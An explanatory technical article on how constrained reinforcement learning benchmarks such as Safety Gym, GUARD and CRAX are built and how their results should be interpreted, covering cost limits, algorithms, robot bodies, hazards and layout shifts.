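# Designing and judging benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning

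## What a constrained reinforcement learning benchmark tests

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records events the designer wants to limit, such as collisions. The aim is to get the highest score possible while keeping the cost within a set limit.

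A benchmark is a shared set of tests that researchers use to compare algorithms. In constrained reinforcement learning, the typical test is a simulation of a robot in a cluttered arena, with places to reach and things to avoid. It measures how much reward the trained robot earned and whether its cost stayed within the limit. Both results depend on the robot, the arena, the scoring and the limit, as well as on the algorithm. A conclusion such as "this algorithm satisfies its constraint" therefore applies only to a particular test until someone shows that it holds more widely.

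### Agent, policy, reward and return

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, splits the setting into an agent and an environment. The environment's state is a complete description of the simulated world at a given moment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may omit part of the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A policy can be random, giving each possible action a probability and drawing an action accordingly.

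An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. The starting state, the environment's responses and the policy can all involve chance, so two episodes under the same policy rarely have the same return. Training therefore aims for a high expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

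Safety Gym, the suite that Ray, Achiam and Amodei presented in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), provides a simple example. Its Point robot moves on a plane with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards, so an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and +1. Observations come from motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for approaching a green circle and more for entering it. The circle then moves to a random new place, so a good policy reaches it many times per episode.

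The terms "step" and "action" apply to more than robots. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, that a step can be any stage of decision making and an action can be a motor voltage or the decision to go to graduate school.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs and a limit on each. With a single cost it has these ingredients:

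- $S$, the set of possible states, with $s_t$ the state at step $t$;
- $A$, the set of possible actions, with $a_t$ the action at step $t$;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ (the dynamics);
- $\mu$, the probability distribution from which the starting state comes;
- $T$, the last step of the episode;
- $r$, the reward function, which yields the reward $r_t$ at step $t$;
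- $c$, the cost function, which yields the cost $c_t$ at step $t$, separately from the reward;
- $d$, the cost limit.

Write $\pi$ for a policy, $\tau$ for an episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ for the average over the episodes that $\pi$ produces. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

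$J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected episodic cost. A policy $\pi$ is feasible if $J_c(\pi)\le d$, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If there are several costs, each can have its own limit. Ray and colleagues simplify this in their experiments by using a single cost, with $c_t = 1$ whenever the robot does anything unsafe and $c_t = 0$ otherwise, so the episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps.

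Suppose that training could produce only three policies for the Point robot, and that the designer sets $d = 25$ unsafe steps per episode.

| Policy | Expected return $J_r$ | Expected episodic cost $J_c$ | Feasible at $d=25$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (drives straight through danger zones) | 30 | 60 | No |
| Detour (goes round most of them) | 22 | 24 | Yes |
| Timid (hardly moves) | 10 | 2 | Yes |

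The solution is the detour policy. The timid policy's cost is far below the limit, but the CMDP does not reward it for that. Ray and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If the limit were $d = 70$, the direct policy would be feasible and would be the solution. An agent trained on reward alone would then pass, so the test would not measure how an algorithm handles cost. A benchmark can measure this only if its constraint is binding, meaning that an agent trained on reward alone would break it.

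The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. Four episodes of the detour policy might have costs of 5, 8, 3 and 80. Their mean is 24, so the policy passes, even though one of the four episodes had a cost more than three times the limit. A policy with a cost of 26 in every episode fails. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a soft constraint, under which some episodes may exceed the limit as long as others fall far enough below it. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wachi, Shen and Sui review other forms of constraint, such as limits on the probability of a bad episode or on the cost at each step.

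Definitions also differ in how they add up the cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a discounted sum, in which the cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. An agent with an average cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps has an episodic cost of 25 by the plain sum and about 2.5 by the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.99$. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, the most recent suite considered here, define their constraint with discounting but judge policies by the plain sum, against a limit of 25. Anyone who compares limits across papers has to check which sum each limit refers to.

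### The four parts of a scenario

To build a test, a designer chooses an agent model (the body to control), an environment (the world to put it in), a reward structure (what to reward) and a target constraint (what to limit). Together these make up a scenario. The table relates these parts to the CMDP and to PointGoal1, a ready-made Safety Gym environment.

| Part | What it fixes in the CMDP | In PointGoal1 |
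|---|---|---|
| Agent model | The actions $A$, the observations, and the part of the dynamics $P$ that belongs to the body | Point robot with two actuators, lidar and motion sensors |
| Environment | The states $S$, the rest of $P$, the starting distribution $\mu$ and the episode length $T$ | An arena with a goal, several danger zones and one fragile vase, in a new random layout each episode |
| Reward structure | The reward function $r$ | Reward for progress towards the goal and for reaching it |
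| Target constraint | The cost function $c$, the form of the requirement, and the limit $d$ | $c_t = 1$ in a danger zone; no cost for hitting the vase; form and limit left open |

In the strict theory, the agent model, meaning the robot's body, is not part of the agent. Sutton and Barto place motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware in the environment, and only the decision-making in the agent. For a benchmark, it is more useful to treat the body as a separate component, since designers swap bodies while keeping the same arena. But a new body also changes the dynamics and the state, which includes the robot's joint angles and velocities.

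The parts also affect one another. In CRAX, an episode with a legged robot that can fall ends when the robot's torso leaves a set range of heights, so the choice of body affects how long episodes last and how much cost can build up. The vase in PointGoal1 is part of the environment because it is a solid object that can get in the robot's way. It would be part of the target constraint only if the cost function assigned a cost to touching it, as it does in the harder PointGoal2.

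Published suites divide the same material in other ways. Ray and colleagues offer a choice of robot, task and constraint elements, with each task including its reward and its objects (buttons to press, a box to push). They supply a cost signal at each step but leave the constraint function to the algorithm and the limit to the human designer. A Safety Gym environment is therefore an incomplete scenario, and two papers can report on the same one with different limits. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) names only agents and tasks, and defines the costs inside the task. In Gather, for instance, the agent earns reward for apples and incurs cost for touching bombs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to separate lists of robots, tasks and constraints. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts all three into the name of each test, so `Goal_Point_8Hazards` is the Goal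 task with the Point robot and eight static danger zones. The name omits the limit, which is zero throughout the GUARD experiments and so much stricter than CRAX's limit of 25.

### Why cost is separate from reward

Ray and colleagues argue against the simpler approach of using one number, in which the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the difference. Their main reason is that no one can work out the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before training.

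The three policies above show why. If each unit of cost takes $\lambda$ off the score, the learner maximises $J_r - \lambda J_c$. The direct policy scores $30 - 60\lambda$, the detour $22 - 24\lambda$ and the timid policy $10 - 2\lambda$. The detour wins only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.22 and 0.55. With a smaller penalty the robot drives through the danger zones, and with a larger one it hardly moves. To find this range, the designer would need to know the returns and costs of policies that training has yet to discover. If every reward doubles, the range shifts to between 0.44 and 1.09, even though the safety requirement is still at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.

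Achiam and colleagues showed in simulation that two penalties that look close together can fail in opposite ways. They trained a four-legged robot to circle inside a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the learned policies had massive constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5, the robot never learned to earn reward. The only other value they tried was 50, so a penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked.

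In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues similarly argue that hand-built rewards in general take several rounds of adjustment and invite reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. They propose using constraints to specify desired behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to safety. In one test environment, they reward the agent for reaching a green tile and use separate constraints for looking at a marker, keeping up an energy level and staying out of lava.

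Another reason Ray and colleagues give is that a fixed penalty might eventually produce a safe policy but allow any amount of unsafe behaviour during training. They hold that constraints solve this problem too, but this argument is weaker because the CMDP only states which policies are acceptable. As they acknowledge, it does not describe how to keep every policy acceptable during training, which is left to the algorithm. How much this matters depends on where training takes place. Gronauer deliberately disregards violations during training, because a policy that learns in a simulator and later moves to a real robot harms nothing while it learns. Ray and colleagues expect more training to happen directly in the real world, where exploratory mistakes can cause harm.

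A more basic objection is that the designer still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, so constraints move the problem of specifying good behaviour without solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. They conjecture that a learned cost carries over between tasks better than a learned reward does, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, but their experiments do not test this. For a benchmark, the objection means that a low measured cost is evidence only about the events that the cost function records.

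### How the two main kinds of algorithm work

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let the training process set its size. They look for a policy and a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates its cost, and changes the weight to $\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, or to zero if that is negative, where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. It then improves the policy on reward minus weighted cost, and repeats. The weight rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it. With the same three policies as before, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a starting weight of 0.20, the direct policy scores highest at first. Its cost of 60 is 35 over the limit, so the weight rises to 0.55. The timid policy then scores highest by a small margin. Its cost is 23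 under the limit, so the weight falls to 0.32, where the detour scores highest. The detour's cost of 24 is just under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.01 per round, and after ten rounds the direct policy scores highest again. Real policies change more gradually, but the swings in this example reflect a real weakness, which is that the weight responds to violations only after they have happened. Achiam and colleagues note that this kind of update guarantees a feasible policy only at convergence. Zhao and colleagues go further and list the Lagrangian version they test as having no theoretical guarantee of constraint satisfaction. The method combines easily with standard algorithms for unconstrained learning, chiefly Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), hence names such as TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

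Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to respect the limit at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the next one by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Adv}_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Adv}_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{Adv}_r$, the advantage, is how much more return an action brings than $\pi_k$ would get on average from the same state, and $\mathrm{Adv}_c$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages use states that $\pi_k$ visited and actions that the new policy would take there, so the algorithm can predict the new policy's cost from data it already has. $D$ is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. $\delta$ limits that difference to a small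 trust region, because the prediction is good only close to $\pi_k$. In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost terms and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, then shortens the step if a check on the sampled data shows the predicted cost over the limit. It recalculates the weight on cost at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries the weight over from one update to the next. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy exceeds $d$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. The bound applies to the exact update, not the approximate one used in practice, and it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta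 = 0.01$, it allows an excess of about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. Once $\epsilon$ passes roughly 0.07, the allowed excess is larger than any possible cost, so only experiments can show whether CPO keeps to its limit.

### Five suites

Most of the evidence about these algorithms comes from a few simulated suites that draw heavily on the same earlier work. Gronauer took the Circle and Gather tasks from Achiam and colleagues' experiments, and Reach from Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD both extend Safety Gym, and CRAX's navigation and velocity tasks derive from Safety-Gymnasium. Agreement between results on two suites is therefore weaker confirmation than if the suites had been designed independently.

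The suites run on physics engines, which calculate how simulated bodies move and collide. MuJoCo is the most common. CRAX uses MuJoCo XLA, a version that runs thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues claim that GUARD has 11 agents but describe eight. The other three are presumably the Safety Gym robots, since one of them, Point, appears in their tests.

| Suite | Simulator | Agents | Tasks | Kinds of constraint |
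|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 2019, Ray and colleagues | MuJoCo | Point, Car, Doggo (four-legged) | Goal, Button, Push | Danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022, Gronauer | PyBullet | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant (four-legged) | Circle, Gather, Reach, Run | Leaving a safe zone, touching bombs or obstacles, crossing boundaries, speeding |
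| Safety-Gymnasium, 2023, Ji and colleagues | MuJoCo; Isaac Gym for robotic hands | Point, Car, Doggo, Racecar, Ant; multi-agent bodies; pairs of hands | Velocity, Run, Circle, Goal, Push, Button; hand tasks | Speed limits, pillars, danger zones, boundary walls, vases, moving objects |
| GUARD, 2023 (journal version 2024), Zhao and colleagues | MuJoCo | Swimmer, Ant, Walker, Humanoid, Hopper, two robot arms, Drone; also Point | Goal, Push, Chase, Defense, some in 3D versions | Safety Gym's elements, plus floating danger zones and "ghosts" that pursue the robot |
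| CRAX, 2026, Tomilin and colleagues | MuJoCo XLA | Point, Ant, Humanoid, Spider, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Reacher (a two-link arm) | Goal, Circle, Push, Velocity, Height, Lift, Pathway, Reach | Hazards, speed, height, forbidden foot contact, boundaries |

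## Choosing the agent model

An agent model consists of a body, an action space and a set of observations. The body determines how hard it is to move, even without safety constraints. The action space determines the physical effect of the policy's outputs, and the observations provide the information available for computing them.

### The body and its dynamics

Safety Gym's three robots differ mainly in how much coordination they need. Point is easy to steer because it has separate controls for driving and turning. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them to go straight or turn. Doggo is a quadruped with twelve controls, two at each hip and one at each knee, and no single control moves it forwards. Its policy has to learn a gait before it can earn much reward, and then learn to steer around the danger zones. To make early training easier, Ray and colleagues designed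 Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and carry it some distance.

Robots with the same name can have different bodies in different benchmarks. The Humanoid in CRAX has 17 actions. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues lock the Humanoid's arms. They describe six remaining torques but list eight in their table of actions. Ji and colleagues took Point and Car from Safety Gym but adjusted the models to reduce oscillations, so scores for these robots in the two suites are not strictly comparable.

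The number of actuators is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Zhao and colleagues ordered their robots by degrees of freedom and were surprised to find no consistent trend in reward or cost. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with the robot arms, one of which has only three joints, but earned moderate reward at low cost with the legged robots.

### Satisfying the constraint without doing the task

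The 2019 Safety Gym experiments show how much the choice of robot can affect a result. Ray and colleagues tested each robot in six environments, with three seeds per environment and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They reported results relative to unconstrained PPO in the same environment, so a return of 0.5 means half of PPO's return. The violation score is the number of unsafe steps above 25, divided by the same number for PPO. It is 0 for any policy within the limit and 1 for a policy that exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does.

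| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: violation | Car: return | Car: violation | Doggo: return | Doggo: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
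| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violations with any of the robots. It kept about a third of PPO's return with Point and Car, and none of it with Doggo. The Doggo result still counts as constraint satisfaction, because the CMDP sets an upper limit on cost but no lower limit on return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that satisfies the constraint above any agent that does not, so this Doggo ranks above one that reaches its goals by walking through danger zones.

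The result shows little about safe behaviour, because a robot that fails to reach goals has little reason to go near the hazards on the way. Doggo may have stood still or wandered aimlessly, since either could produce a return near zero, and the violation score is the same for a cost of 2 as for a cost of 24. Over all of training, Doggo's cost rate under PPO-Lagrangian was 0.218 times its rate under PPO, so it did run into hazards at some stage.

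Unconstrained training helps to show why a constrained agent failed. For every robot and task, Safety Gym includes a version with no unsafe elements. If PPO fails in that version, the problem lies in the body, the reward or the amount of training, not the constraint. If PPO succeeds there and also earns a high return at a high cost when hazards are present, the robot can move and the constraint is binding. A constrained algorithm that then earns nothing in the version with hazards has failed to learn to move safely. Doggo fits this last case, since Ray and colleagues found that it learned to walk and earned high returns among the hazards when it was trained without regard to cost.

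One possible explanation is that the penalty grows too early. If a robot enters danger zones before it learns a useful gait, the weight on cost rises while the robot is still earning little reward, and moving less becomes the better policy. Ray and colleagues did not test this, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that a weight that adjusted very quickly swung between extremes and reduced Doggo's return. They added a term proportional to the current excess cost, which damped the swings and kept returns relatively high in two Doggo environments. However, their cost limits ranged from 50 to 200, and their policy network had a memory, which the 2019 networks lacked. Their results show that a quadruped can learn under a constraint, but they do not show that the new term alone would have made this possible at a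 limit of 25.

The task matters too. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian with Doggo earned 0.05 of PPO's return in the Goal task, with a cost that rounds to zero. In the Circle task, with the same robot and the same cost limit of 25, it earned 0.77 of PPO's return at 0.46 of the permitted cost. Doggo's body alone therefore does not explain its failure in the Goal task.

Training an agent without the constraint first, so that it learns skills such as walking before it faces a penalty, helped in only one of the four tasks on which Tomilin and colleagues tried it. Using the hardest version of each task, they trained PPO without a constraint for half of the allotted steps, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for constrained algorithms. The task where this helped requires a two-legged robot to place its feet between hazards. In a task with a robot arm, all but one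 of the constrained methods ended up over the limit.

Unconstrained runs cannot show whether safe success is possible. In the hardest version of CRAX's Lift task, a six-legged robot incurs cost whenever any of four specified feet touches the ground. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9, while five constrained methods earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1 at costs between 1.1 and 1.6. PPO's result shows that the robot can walk, but not that it can walk on the other two feet. No method tested got the robot to walk within the cost limit, so the algorithms may be too weak or the task may be impossible. Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless award a "win" to the safe method with the highest reward, which here was 0.1.

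A designer can guard against such empty passes by running a policy that always outputs zero and recording its return and cost. If a constrained algorithm does no better than this policy, its results are not evidence that it can do the task safely. To show that the task is possible, the designer needs at least one policy, hand-written if necessary, that earns a useful return within the cost limit.

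### The action space

An action for any Safety Gym robot is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Action parameterisation is the choice of what those numbers control, such as speed, force or joint torque, and on what scale. Ray and colleagues warn that this choice can greatly affect methods that correct an action before the robot executes it.

The safety layer of Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, shows why. It monitors a safety signal $h$, such as closeness to a wall, which must stay at or below a limit $H$. A model trained in advance predicts that action $a$ will change the signal to about $h + g\cdot a$, where $g$ lists how sensitive the signal is to each actuator. If the prediction is over the limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action that meets it. When only one constraint is active, this is

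$$a^{*}=a-k\,g,\qquad k=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{h+g\cdot a-H}{g\cdot g}\Big).$$

"Nearest" here means nearest in the numbers the policy outputs, so it depends on their scale. Take a craft with one thruster pushing north and another pushing east, and a diagonal wall to the north-east. Let $h=0$, $H=1$ and $g=(1,1)$. If the policy proposes full thrust on both, $(1,1)$, the layer reduces both equally, to $(0.5,0.5)$. Now suppose the designer rescales the east action so that 0.5 gives the thrust that 1 gave before. The same physical proposal becomes $(1,0.5)$, and $g$ becomes $(1,2)$. The layer changes the proposal to $(0.8,0.1)$, which is $(0.8,0.2)$ in the original units. Both corrected actions meet the limit, but the second sends the craft mostly north. If the goal lies to the east, the rescaling alone will lower the reward.

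Whether actions set velocity or force also matters. The safety layer looks one step ahead, which is enough only if a single action can remove the danger. Dalal and colleagues tested it on a ball whose velocity the policy sets directly and on a spaceship that the policy pushes with thrusters and that keeps moving under its own momentum. To allow for inertia, they started corrections 0.1 from the true boundary for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, in spaces about 1 unit wide. With these margins, they recorded no violations in any of ten seeds on four tasks. When Zhao and colleagues tried the same method on more complex bodies, it worked well with a drone and a three-joint arm, but its linear prediction became less accurate with the four-legged Ant, and costs rose significantly. Zero violations with one agent is therefore weak evidence about another whose movements are harder to predict.

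Correction can also make learning harder. In the example with the original scale, the proposals $(1,1)$ and $(0.7,0.7)$ both become $(0.5,0.5)$. The craft moves the same way and earns the same reward, so the learner cannot tell which proposal was better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They find that it does more harm when training treats the correction as part of the policy than when it treats it as part of the environment. Anyone reporting results for such a method should therefore say which treatment they used.

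Even methods that make no safety corrections have to keep actions within the range the robot accepts. CRAX smoothly squashes the policy's output into that range. In the Safety-Gymnasium setup that Tomilin and colleagues compared it with, the policy can output any number and the simulator clips it. On nearly the same Ant task, the initial reward was about −10 with squashing and −175 with clipping, because the reward penalizes large actions and the Safety-Gymnasium setup calculates that penalty before clipping. The gap closed during training, but it could distort a comparison based on early rewards.

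### The observations

Safety Gym's standard observations make hazards easier to detect than they would be for many real robots. Each lidar sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the policy does not have to distinguish goals from hazards. By default, the simulator also computes the readings from the objects' positions instead of tracing rays through the scene, so an object can be detected even when another is in front of it. With camera images, the policy has to infer the types and positions of objects from pixels.

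Tomilin and colleagues, in experiments published in June 2026, compared learning from images with learning from state vectors, which are lists of sensor readings. They trained four algorithms: unconstrained PPO; PPO-Lagrangian; P3O, which raises a penalty when cost exceeds the limit; and FOCOPS, which restricts the size of each policy update, as CPO does. Each algorithm learned from state vectors or from 64-by-64-pixel images, taken by a camera either on the robot or outside it. The main results come from the easiest versions of Goal, Push and Circle with the Point robot, with ten seeds each.

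All four algorithms earned less reward from the on-board camera than from state vectors, and even less from the outside camera. None learned to push the block using the outside camera. With images, the constrained algorithms also had more difficulty staying within the cost limit, especially with the outside camera, and the confidence intervals were wider.

No algorithm learned anything useful from images in the other five CRAX environments, which involve a robot arm, a two-legged walker, a six-legged spider and a humanoid with two different tasks. Unconstrained PPO failed too, so these runs provide no evidence about how well the algorithms handle constraints. They also don't isolate how images affect learning with more complex bodies, because the tasks differ as well.

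The comparison also changed more than the observations, because the image policies used a different and larger network. They received a single frame at a time, which cannot show how fast anything is moving, so a short sequence of frames might have narrowed the gap. All four algorithms were model-free, meaning they learn without building a model of how the environment responds to actions. *ActSafe* (2024) presents a method that does learn such a model, and reports significantly fewer violations on Safety Gym tasks, including ones with camera input. The CRAX results therefore do not rule out safe learning from images with other kinds of algorithm.

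### What to hold fixed

To compare algorithms, a designer should keep the whole agent model fixed, including the version of the robot's model, the scale and clipping of actions, and the sensors. To compare bodies, the designer should fix the arena, task, cost function, algorithm, and the way the robot senses goals and hazards. Three other quantities need more thought, because fixing their values can make the comparison less fair.

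- **Training steps.** Ray and colleagues gave Doggo 100 million steps and the other robots 10 million. With equal training, a quadruped may score badly simply because it is still learning to walk. A reasonable approach is to train each body until unconstrained PPO stops improving, give the constrained algorithms the same number of steps, and report that number.
- **The cost limit in real time.** In CRAX, one step lasts 0.008 seconds for Point and 0.05 seconds for Ant. A limit of 25 unsafe steps therefore allows Point 0.2 seconds in danger and Ant 1.25 seconds. Differences in episode length between agents can widen such gaps.
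- **Physical limits.** Tomilin and colleagues set speed limits relative to what each body reaches without a constraint, which in the easiest version gives 2.62 metres per second for Ant and 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper. If Hopper had Ant's limit, the constraint would not bind.

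## Choosing the environment

The environment determines which unsafe events can happen and how hard they are to avoid. It can also let an agent pass without the skill the designer wants to test, for instance by standing still or repeating one route that happens to be safe. The main choices are the type and density of hazards, the layout, the episode length and the disturbances.

### The kind of hazard

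Ray and colleagues point out that Safety Gym's five kinds of hazard pose different problems because they behave differently when the robot encounters them.

| Hazard | Behaviour | Ability it tests | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger zone | A circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | Giving up the shortest route | Crossing zones for as long as the cost limit allows |
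| Vase | A small block that moves when the robot hits it | Careful movement near objects | Pushing the vase aside for a few steps of cost |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Steering around solid objects | Avoiding it for the sake of reward alone |
| Wrong button | A button that may be the goal at another time | Telling the current goal from similar objects | Staying away from all buttons |
| Gremlin | An object that moves quickly | Timing and prediction | Parking out of its reach |

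The choice between danger zones and pillars affects whether the constraint binds. A danger zone does not slow the robot down, so an agent trained on reward alone has no reason to avoid it. The same agent learns to go around pillars because they block its way. In a test with only pillars, an agent may therefore have a low cost without having learned anything from the cost signal.

Tomilin and colleagues use both solid and passable hazards in CRAX's Goal task. Touching a solid hazard incurs a fixed cost per step. The cost of a round passable hazard rises from zero at its edge to a maximum at its centre, so an agent can cross the edge at little cost. In CRAX's Push task, the block that the robot has to move passes through hazards at no cost. A designer who wants to protect the block as well as the robot would have to change this.

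Moving hazards make standing still a less reliable way to pass, because a robot that stays in a gremlin's path gets hit. GUARD's "ghosts" make it even less reliable because they pursue the robot.

### Density

If hazards are too sparse, the constraint may not bind. Suppose an agent ignores the hazards and spends its time evenly across the arena. If hazards cover a fraction $f$ of the floor, the agent's cost over $T$ steps is about $fT$, which exceeds the limit $d$ only when $f > d/T$. With $T = 1000$ and $d = 25$, hazards must cover more than 2.5 per cent of the floor. In an arena 4 metres square, a hazard with a radius of 0.2 metres covers about 0.8 per cent, so three hazards give a cost of about 24, which is within the limit, and eight give about 63. Real agents spend more time on the routes between goals, so a designer should check the estimate by training an agent without the constraint.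 At very high densities, the gaps become too narrow for the robot, and standing still may be the only way to stay within the limit.

Safety Gym's difficulty levels differ mainly in the density of unsafe elements. Level 0 has none, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The table shows the same scores relative to unconstrained PPO as before, averaged over nine environments per level.

| Algorithm | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Violation, level 1 | Violation, level 2 |
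|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.428 |

TRPO-Lagrangian kept about half of PPO's return on level 1 and 15 per cent on level 2, with very few violations on either. Constraint satisfaction alone would show almost no difference between the levels. CPO's violation score is lower on level 2, but this score is relative to PPO's excess cost, which is larger when hazards are denser. CPO could therefore exceed the limit by more steps on level 2 and still get a lower score.

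These levels differ in their cost functions as well as their hazard density, because level 2 adds a cost for hitting vases in Goal and pillars in Push. The lower returns on level 2 reflect both differences. Ray and colleagues did not establish the best safe return on either level, so the returns also do not show how much better a safe policy could have done.

### Fixed, random and new layouts

If the hazards and goals are in the same places in every episode, an agent can memorise a safe path. For example, if turning left after two metres avoids every danger zone, a policy that has learned to do this will pass even if it ignores its hazard sensors. Moving one zone onto the path would show whether the policy detects the zones and steers around them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of test. The agent learns in one fixed grid, and the test grid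 has new obstacles on what was the best path. In another grid, a gate that was open during training stays closed until the third time step.

Safety Gym closes this shortcut by rearranging the layout at the start of every episode. The positions vary continuously, so the agent almost never meets the same layout twice and has to use its sensors. However, the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, with the same number of hazards, the same sizes and the same placement rules. If $\omega$ is a layout and $p$ is the training distribution, the test estimates

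$$J_c(\pi;p)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\big[J_c(\pi\mid\omega)\big].$$

A policy can satisfy $J_c(\pi;p)\le d$ but exceed the same limit under another distribution $q$, even if it has memorised nothing. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 10 in open layouts and 70 in crowded ones. If 80 per cent of training layouts are open, its expected cost is 22, which is within a limit of 25. If only half of the layouts are open after deployment, its expected cost rises to 40, above the limit, even though it behaves the same way in each type of layout.

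Ray and colleagues did not divide their layouts into training and test sets, though they say their tools make this easy. A random split would detect memorisation, but to test a new distribution the designer has to change something systematically, such as the number of hazards. Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent on level 1, moving it to level 2 and measuring how quickly it adapts. They also suggest keeping the safety requirements and changing the task, to find out whether the agent forgets how to be safe while learning the new one.

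An experiment outside robotics shows how much a new environment can affect results. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned from a single patient and then treated nine others, who responded differently to insulin. One safety target was to keep blood glucose in the recommended range more than 80 per cent of the time. Seven of the algorithms met this target on the training patient (83 to 89 per cent) but missed it on the new patients (74 to 78 per cent). The eighth, PCPO, was below 40 per cent on both. Training on one patient is like training on one fixed layout, so policies trained on many patients might have shown a smaller drop.

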